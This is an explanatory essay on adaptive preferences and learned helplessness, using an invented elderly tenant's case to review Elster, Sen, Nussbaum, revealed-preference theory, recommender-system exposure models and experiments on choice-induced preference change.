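# Adaptive Preferences and Learned Helplessness: When Inability Looks Like Disinterest

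## Four reasons why someone may have stopped doing something

People who have long been unable to do something often stop wanting to do it, or stop trying. When a desire weakens or a dislike grows for this reason, philosophers and economists call it an adaptive preference. In the best-known account, by the social theorist Jon Elster, people who cannot get something come to reject it without noticing the change. Psychologists describe a related process, learned helplessness, in which a person who has lived through events she could not control becomes passive and stays passive when control returns. To an onlooker, both can look like lack of interest. This confusion is a problem for welfare economists, people who care for the old and the disabled, and, more recently, designers of AI assistants that learn what people want by watching what they do.

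In an invented case, Ana is 71 and lives on the fifth floor. The owner of her building took two years to repair a broken lift, and in that time she stopped going out alone. The lift now works, but she still stays in, and nobody knows whether she could manage the street. *Vertical Lift Systems and Health Outcomes in Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, a 2026 review, links the absence of a lift to lower mobility and less social activity among older people.

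Four explanations fit what Ana's neighbours see. The first is disinterest. Ana never much cared to go out alone; she went because the shopping needed doing, and a neighbour's son does it now. The second is inability. She still wants to go out but cannot, because her hip has got worse or the kerbs are too high, and the lift was only one of several restrictions. The third is adaptive preference. She used to want to go out but no longer does, because for two years she could not. The fourth is learned helplessness. She could manage the street and would like to, but she does not try because she expects to fail.

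More than one of these reasons could apply to a real Ana. Two years indoors may have weakened both her legs and her wish to go out. She may also not have heard about the repair, which somebody could settle by telling her.

### What an observer can find out

An observer can collect three kinds of evidence: what Ana does, what she says she wants when asked (her stated want), and how she does in a test of ability, such as walking to the corner and back with a physiotherapist beside her. In principle, each of the four explanations should leave traces in this evidence.

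| Explanation | Behaviour | Does she say she wants to go out? | Test of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterest | Stays in | No | Pass or fail |
| Inability | Stays in | Yes | Fail |
| Adaptive preference | Stays in | No | Pass or fail |
| Learned helplessness | Stays in | Yes | Pass, if she really tries |

Ana's behaviour is the same in every row, so observing it can't separate the four explanations. Asking her whether she wants to go out narrows them down, since a no points to disinterest or adaptive preference and a yes points to inability or learned helplessness. The walk to the corner then separates inability from learned helplessness. Nothing in the table separates disinterest from adaptive preference, because they describe the same present state and differ only in how it came about. To tell them apart, an observer needs to know what Ana did and said before the lift broke, or what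 she comes to want after she has been able to go out again for some months.

A US survey shows the value of asking people whether an activity matters to them as well as whether they do it. *Home but still engaged* (Szanton, Roberts and colleagues, 2016) used interviews with 7,197 people aged 65 and over who lived in the community. Of these, 473 were homebound, meaning they had gone out once a week at most in the past month. Interviewers asked separately whether a person had done each of four activities, whether the activity mattered to them, and whether health or transport had got in the way. Among the homebound, 70.0% said visiting friends and family mattered and 25.2% said the same of clubs and classes. Of the homebound people who cared about religious services, 59.7% had attended none in the past month, and 64.1% said health had kept them away at some point.

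*Participation and the Well-Being of Older Adults with ADL Disabilities*, a 2026 study built on the same survey, scores each activity as one or zero and averages the scores. It leaves out the follow-up questions about what prevented someone from taking part, to keep the measure consistent and the model simple, and acknowledges this as a limitation. As a result, a woman whose arthritis keeps her from church gets the same zero for that activity as a woman who never cared for church.

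Szanton and colleagues also found that the homebound valued fewer of the activities than people who got out more. Adaptive preference would produce this result, but so would disinterest, since people who care less about going out will go out less. Depression could also lower both how much people value activities and how often they go out, and 43.5% of the homebound had symptoms of it. A survey taken at one date is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

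Another weakness of stated wants is that wanting to do something and expecting to cope with it are hard to separate in conversation. In interviews for *A meaningful daily life in nursing homes*, the residents who did not want to go outside were the ones who felt they could no longer cope with anything. Their "no" would go under disinterest or adaptive preference in the table, but learned helplessness or inability may well be the cause. One remedy is to ask about the wish and the opportunity separately, as interviewers do in *Individual and environmental factors underlying life space of older people*, the plan for a cohort study of how far older people move about. They ask whether a person would like to be more active, and then whether the person would have the opportunity. Someone who answers yes and then no has what the researchers call an unmet physical activity need. The method still misses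 anyone who has already lost the wish, because they answer no to the first question and are not counted.

People can also be wrong about their own preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), fifty participants compared pairs of situations in which they might want software to draft an email, then reported what had driven their choices. They ranked urgency first, but their choices implied it mattered least. A model that weighted the factors according to participants' reports predicted 57.7% of their choices, while one that used weights inferred from the choices predicted 61.3%. The gap is small and both scores are modest. The result supports trusting behaviour over words only when both options were open to people, as they were to these participants but not to Ana for two years.

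Her estimate of her own ability is no more reliable. About one older adult in three overestimates or underestimates their balance, according to research cited in *Recalibrating disparities in perceived and actual balance abilities in older adults*. If Ana says she would fall, the observer learns what she expects to happen, which is useful for identifying learned helplessness but less useful for establishing inability.

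Testing what someone can do also has limits, because they may do more or less in daily life than in a test. The World Health Organization's classification of functioning distinguishes capacity, what someone can do in a standard setting, from performance, what they do in daily life. Ruiz-Garrós, Laborda Soriano and colleagues (2025), in *Disparity between capacity and performance in the International Classification of Functioning*, give the example of an older person who can walk 500 metres in a clinic but walks only short distances indoors at home, because of obstacles or a fear of falling. Trained interviewers rated both capacity and performance for a random subsample of 129 people aged 50 and over in Aragón, Spain. In domestic life, 40.5% performed below their capacity, as did 17% in mobility. In community life, 13.3% performed above their capacity, presumably because the people and places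 around them helped.

Ana could pass a walking test in the corridor and still be unable to cross the road, or fail it and still be able to cross with a neighbour's arm. A person who expects to fail may also give up after ten steps, and the physiotherapist will then record this as inability.

### Why choice passes for preference

Suppose the owner of Ana's building puts a counter on the lift and finds that fifth-floor residents hardly use the lift. He will probably conclude that they don't need it. Economists call the formal version of this inference revealed preference. A person reveals that she prefers x to y if she chooses x when y is also available. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, note that economists usually go further and treat these revealed preferences as the person's true interests. There are good reasons to rely on choices, since they are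 easy to record and the observer does not have to decide for other people what is good for them.

University libraries also treat unused books as unwanted when they rely on download counts to decide which electronic books to renew, though they hold far more than anyone can browse. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (Veenstra and Muñoz-Arias, 2026) reports that 33,162 of the 35,624 titles available at one Turkish university had no recorded use. It lists four states that would each produce a zero count: the system never displayed the title, the system displayed it but nobody noticed, a reader noticed it and passed it over, or a reader used it through a channel the counter missed. Only in the third case has a reader expressed a preference against the book.

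Designers of recommender systems, the software that picks which films or products to show, met this problem earlier. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) points out that their standard measures treat what users do as the ground truth about what satisfies them. But a user may not have clicked on an item because she dislikes it or because she never saw it, a distinction central to the survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020). *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation* (2015) partly addresses this with a model that estimates separately whether a user saw an item and whether she wanted it. When the model predicts that she would like something she has not clicked, it gives the missing click less weight.

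All these readings assume that the option was open and that the person knew it was. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) shows how to infer preferences without assuming the person knew about every open option. In its model, a person picks the best of the options she considers, and removing an option she wasn't considering doesn't change which others she considers. If she chooses x, and removing y changes her choice, she must have been considering y, so she prefers x to y.

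We can't use this method to determine why Ana stays in. She stayed in when going out was impossible and still does now that it is possible. She would do this if she preferred staying in, but also if going out no longer crossed her mind. Comparing this with her behaviour before the breakdown shows that something changed, but not whether it was her wants or her attention.

People may leave an option unused for reasons other than taste, even when they know about it and can take it. Beshears and colleagues describe four American companies that changed the default in their pension plans. Six months after joining the firm, 25% to 43% of employees were in the plan when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them and let them leave. Employees had the same two options under both defaults, so the lower figure can hardly measure how many wanted a pension. Beshears and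 colleagues warn against inferring what people want from their behaviour under five conditions, including passive choice and limited personal experience. Both apply to Ana, for whom staying in has become the default.

In *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, Berneman (2016) argues that a choice requires a preference, a belief about what is available, and the power to carry it out. Observers who overlook that last requirement can mistake inability for disinterest, and robots can make a similar mistake. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys an expensive, flashy pack of peanuts because she cannot see the plain one that costs less and holds more. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging and paying extra.

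*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee upright. At best, she can keep the cup from tipping over completely. If the robot assumes she could have steered it perfectly, it learns that she wants the coffee spilled.

Every observer has to make some assumptions. Köszegi and Rabin (2008) point out in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* that even inferring that people like blueberries because they pick them assumes they would rank the berries the same way if somebody else did the picking, which no choice can check. They recommend weak assumptions that also make mistakes visible. For example, one can have people bet on an event, infer from the bets how likely they think it is, and compare that with how often it happens. A similar test would suit Ana. An observer could ask how many times out of ten she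 would expect to reach the corner and back, then walk it with her a few times. If she says two and manages it on every walk, learned helplessness becomes much more likely relative to inability.

### Neglect and pestering

Philosophers who follow the economist Amartya Sen have terms for what the lift counter doesn't record. A capability is something a person can do or be if she chooses, and a functioning is a capability she has realised. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* uses the term conversion factors for the personal, social and environmental conditions, such as a sound hip or a working lift, that determine whether she can turn her resources into a capability. The standard illustration, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both are equally undernourished, but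 only the person who is fasting could have eaten.

Ana's functioning is the same under all four explanations, but what she is free to do differs. Respecting her freedom would normally mean not interfering when she leaves a capability unused. But Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that a person may have a capability and believe that she lacks it or ought not to use it, and an observer will then mistake her not using it for a free choice.

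When people mistake inability for disinterest, they stop offering help. The volunteer who used to offer Ana a walk crosses her off the list, and nobody checks whether the kerbs are stopping her. This could happen to many people, since a review cited in *Promoting outdoor recreation among older adults in Sweden* found that about a third of older adults have unmet mobility needs.

AI systems that give advice make a related mistake when they assume an option is open. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a participant who had told an assistant about their muscular dystrophy said they felt unwell, and it replied, "Why don't you get up and take a walk?" *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi et al., 2026) tested 15 language models on 400 requests for help from fictional people whose circumstances ruled out the obvious remedies, such as a doctoral student who can't attend her father's burial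 because of a travel ban. Every model scored lower on whether the person could act on its advice than on whether it had understood the situation. The drop averaged 24%, but it was 5% for the strongest model, GPT-6.1-Sol, so this failure may be shrinking.

The opposite mistake is to treat a settled decision as a symptom, when people also turn down help for ordinary reasons. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), researchers ran an experiment on dividing tasks between people and AI, then asked participants whether they would have liked help deciding who did what. Most had no inclination to ask an AI, and the main reasons they gave were that the task was simple enough and that the decision should be their own. About a fifth were open to help from a person but not from an AI, so a refusal can also depend on who is offering.

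Robeyns warns scholars to look hard for other interpretations before they conclude that someone's preferences are adaptive, or they may see adaptation where there is none. If Ana is tired of the street and likes being in her flat, a daily reminder that the lift is working again is a nuisance, and an insult if she has already explained why she stays in.

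## Sour grapes: how wants shrink to fit what is possible

Elster's model of an adaptive preference is Aesop's fable of the fox and the grapes. A hungry fox jumps at a bunch of grapes, cannot reach it, and walks off saying the grapes were sour anyway. Elster published his account as an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), a collection edited by Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams, and a slightly different version became a chapter of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983).

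In Elster's account, a person wants something but comes to believe she can't have it. Wanting what she has no hope of getting is uncomfortable, and Elster thinks it very hard to live with. The discomfort sets off what he calls a drive, which lowers her opinion of the thing until she no longer minds being without it. She neither chooses nor notices this change. Elster draws on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people find it unpleasant when their own thoughts or actions conflict, and change one of them to end the conflict.

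Suppose Ana used to love the Saturday market. When the lift in her building breaks, she misses the market badly and rings the owner every week. By the second winter she no longer rings, and when her sister mentions the market, Ana says it was always crowded and overpriced. She never decided to think so. If a visitor asks why she stays in, she will talk about the crowds but not the lift.

The fable fits Elster's account less well than it seems to. A fox who says the grapes are sour has a false belief about them, whereas Elster means a change in how much someone values a thing while her view of the facts stays the same. The fox could have stopped wanting the grapes without believing anything false about them. Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, thinks too few readers notice this difference. A photograph of the open market will change Ana's mind if she stays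 in because she wrongly believes it has closed, but not if she has stopped caring about it.

### What adaptation is not

Elster compares adaptive preferences with six other processes, some of which would leave a person with the same wants. The examples here are Ana's.

| Process | What it would look like | How it differs from an adaptive preference |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from experience | Stuck at home, she takes up painting and finds she likes it better than the market | She knows more than she did, and going back to the old situation would not undo the change |
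| Precommitment | She rents on the fifth floor on purpose, to keep away from the betting shop | Her want caused the restriction |
| Manipulation | The owner persuades his tenants that going out is unwise, so that they stop complaining | Somebody else shapes the want on purpose |
| Character planning | She decides to stop pining for the market and works at enjoying her balcony | She changes her own wants deliberately |
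| Wishful thinking | She tells herself that the owner will mend the lift next week | Her view of the facts changes, and her wants do not |
| Counter-adaptive want | She never cared for the market until the lift broke, and now she longs for it | The restriction makes the want grow |

Returning a person to their earlier circumstances can help an observer tell resignation from learning. Sen had suggested that a farm worker who is reluctant to move to the city may come to like it once he lives there. Elster asks why he comes to like it. Sending him back to the farm will restore his old preference if he had merely resigned himself to the city, but not if he had learned what city life is like. Elster doesn't treat this as a perfect test, because addictions are also hard to reverse and are not learning.

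Suppose Ana's interest in the market comes back once the lift has been working for a while. According to Elster, a person whose options change may adapt again and want whatever the new situation offers, or she may stop adapting altogether. The proof that she had stopped would be that she most wants something she still can't have. If Ana goes back to the market and then complains that there is no bus to the sea, Elster would count the complaint as a good sign.

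### Two signs and a test

Adaptation usually lowers a person's opinion of what is out of reach, while character planning aims to raise their opinion of what is within reach. In Elster's example, a man in an imperfect marriage can dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he can cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him.

Adaptation also tends to overshoot. Someone who reshapes her wants on purpose can stop when they match her possibilities. A drive can continue past that point, so people may end up wanting less than they could get. Elster takes this idea from the historian Paul Veyne, who found that subjects in the ancient world didn't just obey their rulers but glorified them. People may overshoot partly because their wants adapt to what they believe is possible. Elster suggests that in a society where few people rise, most expect that nobody will. If Ana's grandson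 offered to help her down the stairs once a month and she refused because she "doesn't go in for markets", her wants would have shrunk further than the broken lift required.

Neither sign is conclusive. Elster concedes that in general one can tell adaptation from character planning only by finding out how the want arose. He tentatively proposes a test that compares a person's rankings before and after her options changed. She passes if she has not reversed her preference between any two things. She may become indifferent between things she once ranked, because fine distinctions among unreachable things no longer matter to her. She may also start ranking things she was once indifferent between. But a fox who gives up on grapes has no reason to reverse his ranking of raspberries and strawberries. Elster illustrates a reversal with a free man who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration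 camp than a guard there, but who, once inside, would rather be a guard than a free man.

Ana passes this test if she is now indifferent to the market, but fails if she used to prefer it to television and now prefers television. The test seems too strict on its own. It would also fail her if she had learned during those two years that she loves painting, even though Elster wants preferences that come from learning to count. An observer would also need a record of her old rankings, which nobody is likely to have kept.

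A simpler test doesn't require knowing a want's history. According to Elster, if someone wants to do something and knows she is free to do it or not, necessity cannot have shaped the want. By this test, Ana's preference would stop counting as adaptive as soon as she heard that the lift was working. That seems too quick, since a want that took two years to shrink may take some time to grow back. A better hint for observers, from the same passage, is that someone who wants many things she can't have probably doesn't habitually adapt her wants. Before deciding that Ana lost interest in going out because she had no choice, one might ask what else she wants and isn't getting.

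### What the fox's indifference can justify

Elster was criticizing utilitarianism, which judges a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if somebody fences off the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. Elster replies that the fox thinks so only because he is sure he'll never get them, so his indifference can't justify excluding him. The owner of Ana's building could make the same argument as the utilitarian. He could wait two years, survey the fifth floor, find that hardly anyone still minds about the lift, and conclude that the repair isn't worth the money. His case would get stronger the longer he waited, because more residents would have stopped minding.

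Elster illustrates this with the Industrial Revolution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that villagers get 10 units of satisfaction from village life and would get 6 from life in an industrial town. Then industry arrives and their wants change. They now get 7 from the town, and would get 4 from the village or 9 from a richer industrial society that doesn't exist yet. They are less satisfied than before, but they would refuse to go back to the village.

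A utilitarian who uses only people's rankings cannot say whether industrialisation was good, because the same people preferred the village when they lived there and the town after they moved. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must conclude that they should have stayed in the village, since their satisfaction fell from 10 to 7. Elster finds this unacceptable. The townsfolk are frustrated because they have started to want things for themselves, and he thinks a gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a loss in satisfaction, because otherwise a government could solve its social problems with tranquillisers.

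Utilitarians can reply that only informed wants should count, meaning the wants of people who have tried both lives. Elster accepts this where people have learned something. It doesn't help where wants change back and forth with the situation, since a person who has tried both lives will prefer whichever one she is in.

Another reply is that the townsfolk's frustration comes from unrealistic hopes, which a utilitarian may reasonably discount. Here Elster draws on a well-known finding that American soldiers were more frustrated about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. The usual explanation is that frequent promotions raised the men's hopes too high. Elster suggests that they may instead have released the men from adaptation, so that they began to want a rank they had talked themselves out of wanting. But if hopes and wants rise together, it is hard to tell how much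 of the frustration comes from each, and Elster admits that this leaves a gap in his argument.

Elster concludes that ethics must consider the history of people's wants, because measuring their present satisfaction can't show whether they got what they wanted or stopped wanting it.

### Where does character planning end and adaptation begin?

Elster condemns adaptation but not character planning, so he needs a clear way to distinguish them. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three different distinctions in Elster's writing and argues that none of them works.

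In one place Elster calls adaptation a purely causal process, but character planning has causes too. Elsewhere he stresses that adaptation is unconscious. Colburn points out that most wants also form unconsciously, including the wish for food or sleep, and it would be odd to say that people lose their autonomy every time they feel tired.

Elster also writes that a drive shapes adaptive preferences, while a preference about one's own preferences guides character planning. Colburn challenges this distinction with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband would rather not wash the dishes, but she wishes even more strongly that she had no such disobedient thoughts. If she stifles the wish to leave the dishes, she does so because of a preference about her preferences, as in character planning. Yet her devotion to obedience may itself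 be sour grapes, a response to a society that offers little to independent women.

Colburn thinks all this has one source. Elster says adaptation is bad because it undermines autonomy, but he defines autonomy only as whatever remains after excluding adaptation and similar processes, which is circular. Colburn defines autonomous people as those who decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly. Covert influence prevents this. In his sense, an influence on someone's wants is covert if it can explain them only while it stays hidden.

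His example is a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. The audience wants ice cream in the interval and thinks this is because ice cream is nice. If they learned about the frames, they would either find another reason for wanting it or come to see the craving as not their own. Either way, the hidden frames would no longer be the whole explanation. Likewise, the fox can't keep believing that the grapes are sour if he also believes that he thinks so only because they hang too high. Character planning is never covert, because the planner knows what she is doing and why. Covertness therefore separates sour grapes from character planning, as Elster wanted. It also excludes hunger and sleepiness, which are unconscious but would survive an explanation.

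Donald Bruckner, the main defender of adaptive preferences in this debate, thinks that Colburn has singled out a class of preferences without showing that anything is wrong with them. In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), he distinguishes what first caused a want from what keeps it going and what would justify it. The cinema-goer who hears about the frames and buys an ice cream anyway doesn't seem to have a defective want. According to Breakey, Bruckner holds that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. Bruckner has since added that she should examine how she came by the preference as well as what it is for.

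Both views suggest the same conversation with Ana. Someone who knows her well could kindly mention that she seemed to lose interest in the market around the time the lift broke, and ask what she makes of that. She might say, "Perhaps, but I like my Saturdays now." That answer would satisfy Bruckner. Colburn could agree that she has made the want her own, but hold that until then something she couldn't see had settled it for her. The conversation is limited as a test because the same drive may still affect her as she reflects. Friedman's obedient wife, for example, would probably endorse her obedience.

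In *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), Luc Bovens argues that the fault in sour grapes lies in the preferences themselves, which don't fit together, whereas those formed by character planning do. The fox still likes sweet, ripe fruit but thinks less of this bunch. Someone who plans her character also changes her reasons, so her opinion of the particular thing still follows from what she cares about in general.

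*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) builds on Bovens with the case of a car buyer who ranks fuel economy above a handsome interior because he has a long drive to work. When the economical car becomes unavailable, he decides that interiors matter more, though his drive is as long as ever. Being unable to get the car may be a good reason to stop pursuing it, but it isn't the right kind of reason to change his mind about what makes a car good.

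This gives an observer a clue that doesn't depend on knowing Ana's past. Suppose she says that a good day needs fresh air and some company, but also that she'd rather stay in, where she has neither. Plain disinterest wouldn't usually come with such a mismatch. The clue fails if she has adapted so thoroughly that she no longer cares about fresh air and company either, because her statements will then be consistent. Colburn, following David Zimmerman, dismisses Bovens's proposal for a similar reason, because a theory that looks only at the content of preferences misses some important kinds of adaptation.

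Breakey doubts that the want has gone. He thinks the people in Elster's cases habitually dwell on a thing's defects and work up a dislike for it while still wanting it. This would explain why the change is negative, overshoots, and reverses so easily. When the lover or the promotion becomes available, people admit that they wanted it all along. Breakey separates this from what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, in which a person actually stops wanting something because wanting it was making her unhappy. He regards that as reasonable even when she hardly notices it happening. Ana's visitors would find it hard to tell the two apart until the lift was working again.

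### Does choosing change what people want?

The experiment psychologists most often cite for this kind of change in preferences is older than Elster's essay. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked people to rate some goods, choose between two of them, and then rate the goods again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen item and fall for the rejected one. Psychologists call this the spreading of alternatives, and they took it as evidence that people remove the discomfort of a hard choice by talking themselves into it. For half a century they repeated the experiment with many variations.

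Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the experiment can produce this result even if nobody's preferences change. A rating is a rough measure of what someone likes, and a later choice adds information that the rating missed. Researchers who sort people by their choices are therefore partly sorting them by existing tastes.

An invented example shows the size of the problem. A hundred people rate two posters out of ten, and all of them give poster A a 6 and poster B a 5. But seventy-five of them really prefer A by two points, and the other twenty-five really prefer B by two points, so A leads by one point on average, just as the ratings suggest. Everyone chooses the poster they really prefer. When they rate both posters again, each group's average ratings match its real taste.

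| | People | A's lead, first rating | A's lead, second rating | Apparent shift towards the chosen poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A | 75 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Chose B | 25 | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The average shift towards the chosen poster is 1.5 points, even though nobody has changed their mind. Adding a comparison group that doesn't choose won't fix this if the researchers analyse the results in the usual way. They drop the people who chose the poster they had rated lower, about a quarter of participants in a typical study, and compare the rest with the whole comparison group. In the example, that leaves seventy-five people with a shift of 1 against a comparison group with an average shift of 0.

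Chen and Risen then had some participants evaluate the items twice before choosing. Their evaluations shifted towards the items they later chose, even though the choice could not have caused the shift. Any true effect of choosing must be the extra shift among people who choose after the first evaluation and before the second.

The objection was partly right. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) showed that Chen and Risen's theorem is incorrect as stated, though a version holds in a special case. So rough ratings can easily produce a false shift, as they do with the posters, but they don't guarantee one.

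Other researchers designed experiments in which choices could not reveal existing tastes. Sharot and colleagues (2010) had participants rate holiday destinations and then choose blind between two of them. The participants' ratings still changed afterwards. Johansson and colleagues (2013) misled people about which of two faces they had picked, and those who didn't notice the switch later tended to prefer the face they thought they had chosen. *Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (2014) and *Past Decisions Do Affect Future Choices* also address the objection and find that choosing itself affects preferences. Meta-analyses that pool the corrected experiments find a small to moderate effect.

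This is weaker support for Elster than it may appear, because the people in these experiments gave up an option by choosing another, whereas Ana didn't choose to lose the market. Sharot and colleagues included a condition closer to hers, in which a computer made the decision, and the ratings did not change. Supporting Elster's account of the fox would require evidence from people who lose an option through no decision of their own.

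Chen and Risen's objection is still relevant to Ana's building. Suppose the tenants who most loved going out moved away during the two years without a lift. A survey of the remaining tenants would show less interest in going out than one from before the breakdown, even if no one's wants had changed. An observer might wrongly conclude that people had adapted.

### Options that move out of reach

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested people's reactions to events outside their control. In the week before the 2000 US presidential election, they surveyed 288 people at an airport, a shopping mall and a university in California. The survey opened with a forecast, supposedly from experts, in one of five versions ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush. People then rated how desirable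 each man's presidency would be for them, from 1 to 9.

Republicans rated Bush lower when the forecast gave him a lower chance of winning, and they rated Gore higher when it gave Gore a higher chance. Democrats also rated Gore lower as his forecast odds fell. They rated Bush slightly higher as his odds rose, but this trend was weak and could have been due to chance (p = 0.07). The ratings of people with no party allegiance showed no trend. Party affected ratings far more than the forecasts did, and Republicans still liked Bush much better than Democrats did, whatever the forecast.

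People who read a forecast of a win also learn that many others support the winner, which could sway their opinion by itself. So Kay and colleagues ran a second study in which 203 Stanford students read that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a very large or small rise or cut in tuition fees. The students rated how desirable the change would be on a 15-point scale. They found a large cut less attractive when it was less likely, and a large rise less unattractive when it was more likely. Likelihood made no difference to their ratings of small changes.

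The percentages were an imprecise way to vary how likely the changes seemed. When a separate group of 183 students rated that likelihood on a nine-point scale, those who had read 50% averaged 4.63, only slightly more than the 4.26 average of those who had read 20%. The study also had no group that rated the changes without any forecast, so it shows that ratings rise with likelihood, but not whether people came to like a probable fee rise more than they would have if they'd heard nothing about its chances. And because the students gave their ratings straight after reading the forecast, the study can't show whether a want stays low for as long as Ana's.

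The most useful result for judging Ana is that people adapted only to outcomes that mattered to them. Kay and colleagues argue that a fox who didn't care about the grapes would have no need to belittle them. They cite an earlier lottery experiment by Tom Pyszczynski in which people with poor odds found the prize less attractive, but only if the prize was large. If this carries over to daily life, the tenants whose wants shrank most may be those who used to care most. Evidence that Ana once loved the market would then support the view that she adapted, because it would show both that her wants changed and that she had cared enough for this process to start.

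People also value a goal less after failing at it. *Greener grass or sour grapes?* (Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent, 2020) reports six experiments with 1,304 participants. In most of them, people took a practice version of a cognitive test and then received randomly assigned good or bad feedback. Those who got bad feedback expected to be less happy with a future top score than those who got good feedback did. When everyone then received a top score on the real test, the two groups were about equally happy.

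In Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, Sjåstad explains that the researchers tested whether failure makes success look better, like the greener grass on the other side of the fence, or worse, like the fox's grapes. People who had failed underestimated how good success would feel, which looks like Elster's overshooting, and actually succeeding corrected their estimate.

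It isn't certain, however, that their wants had shrunk. Someone who has just done badly on a test may decide that it's a poor test, which is a change in what they believe, not in what they want. The participants had also had only one setback, minutes earlier, not two years of them. Still, the gap between prediction and experience suggests that if an observer asks Ana how much she would enjoy the market, her answer may be too low. It would be better to ask how much she enjoyed it after a neighbour has taken her there.

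### Forbidden fruit

Restrictions sometimes strengthen wants instead. When something threatens a person's freedom to do a thing, she wants to do it more, which psychologists call reactance. It produces the counter-adaptive wants in the table above. Elster's example is someone who prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London. He worries less about such wants than about adaptive ones, because losing a counter-adaptive want makes a person both freer and more content, whereas getting over sour grapes may make her freer but less content.

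The broken lift could therefore have made Ana want the market more. Whether people want a restricted thing less or more seems to depend partly on whether the restriction looks final. In experiments on new rules, people who believed a rule was certain to take effect viewed it more favorably than a comparison group did, and cared less about the freedom they were about to lose. People who believed the rule might still fail viewed it less favorably and cared more about the freedom.

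This fits Elster's story, in which the fox thinks less of the grapes once he is convinced that he won't get them. It fits the tuition study less well, because students there found a large rise more acceptable at an 80% chance than at a 20% chance, though it was still not certain. They may have had less to rebel against because a fee rise costs students money without forbidding them anything. Kay and colleagues also asked only about outcomes that students could do nothing to prevent, whereas a tenant who can ring the owner every week has some reason to keep wanting the lift.

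If it matters whether a loss seems final, Ana's answer depends on when somebody asks her. In the first month, with the repair due any day, she may want to go to the market more than ever. Once the owner stops answering the telephone, she may begin to find the market overpriced. A notice in the hall with a repair date might make her want to go again, even while the lift is still broken.

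## Deprivation and adjusted wants: Sen and Nussbaum

Elster's fox wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, and the tenants in Ana's building went out before the lift broke. But a woman who grew up in a village without a school may never have wanted to read, so there is no earlier want to compare with what she wants now. Amartya Sen writes mostly about people like her, who have lived with hardship for so long that they expect nothing else.

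Sen's *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987) gives several reasons why deprived people may not seem unhappy. They may be used to inequality, not know that things could change, have given up hope, or accept the existing order as right. He argues that taking pleasure in small mercies then makes sense, and that "cutting desires to shape" protects people from disappointment. Elster thinks the fox loses his autonomy when he finds similar relief. Sen's criticism is of economists, not the people who adjust, because economists judge how well people are doing by how happy they are or how far they get what they want. By that standard, a hungry and overworked woman can appear to be doing well because she wants so little.

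In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum points out that Sen's account, unlike Elster's, includes people who never wanted what they lack. But Sen's examples all concern basic goods such as food and health, whereas Elster's account also covers a short man who stops dreaming of playing professional basketball. Nussbaum, who as a child wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, thinks giving up such hopes is often good.

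Sen also groups together processes that Elster separates. Someone who doesn't know her disease has a cure is wrong about the facts, and someone whose family taught her that school is for boys wants what others trained her to want. Elster would not count either case as sour grapes.

### How silence makes hardship worse

Some anthropologists doubted that the idea of personal welfare applies in traditional societies. They reported that a typical village woman in India, if asked about her own welfare, would not understand the question or would answer about her family's welfare instead. Sen replies that such perceptions can change quickly, for instance when women take paid work. He adds that illness and hunger are bad for a person whether or not she has thought about her own welfare.

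Some of Sen's evidence doesn't depend on anybody's perceptions. In the 1980s there were about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America, but only 93 in India. Sen calculates that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio had matched Africa's, which was 102. Satisfaction surveys could not have revealed this, because they include only people who are alive.

Adjusted wants can also make a person's situation worse. Sen describes a household as a mixture of cooperation and conflict. Husband and wife both gain by living together, but they must decide how to divide the gains, including who eats what and who sees a doctor. In the standard economic model of bargaining, the division depends on each person's interests and on how each would manage if the arrangement broke down. Sen adds that it also depends on what each of them believes about those interests. If the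 wife attaches little value to her own well-being, the division will be less favourable to her.

Suppose a family can afford one visit to the doctor each month. The husband mentions his cough, but the wife doesn't mention her back pain. He goes every month, and after a year his cough has cleared up and she has got used to the pain. She might even say she is well. In Sen's words, "acute inequalities often survive precisely by making allies out of the deprived".

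### Widows, Kerala and Bihar

Sen's best-known example is a 1944 survey taken soon after the Bengal famine. Researchers from the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health asked people near Calcutta about their health, and Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. According to Nussbaum's account of Sen's figures, 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", but only 2.5% of widows did. No widow chose "indifferent", a more subjective answer than "ill". Sen attributed the difference to "quiet acceptance of deprivation and bad fate".

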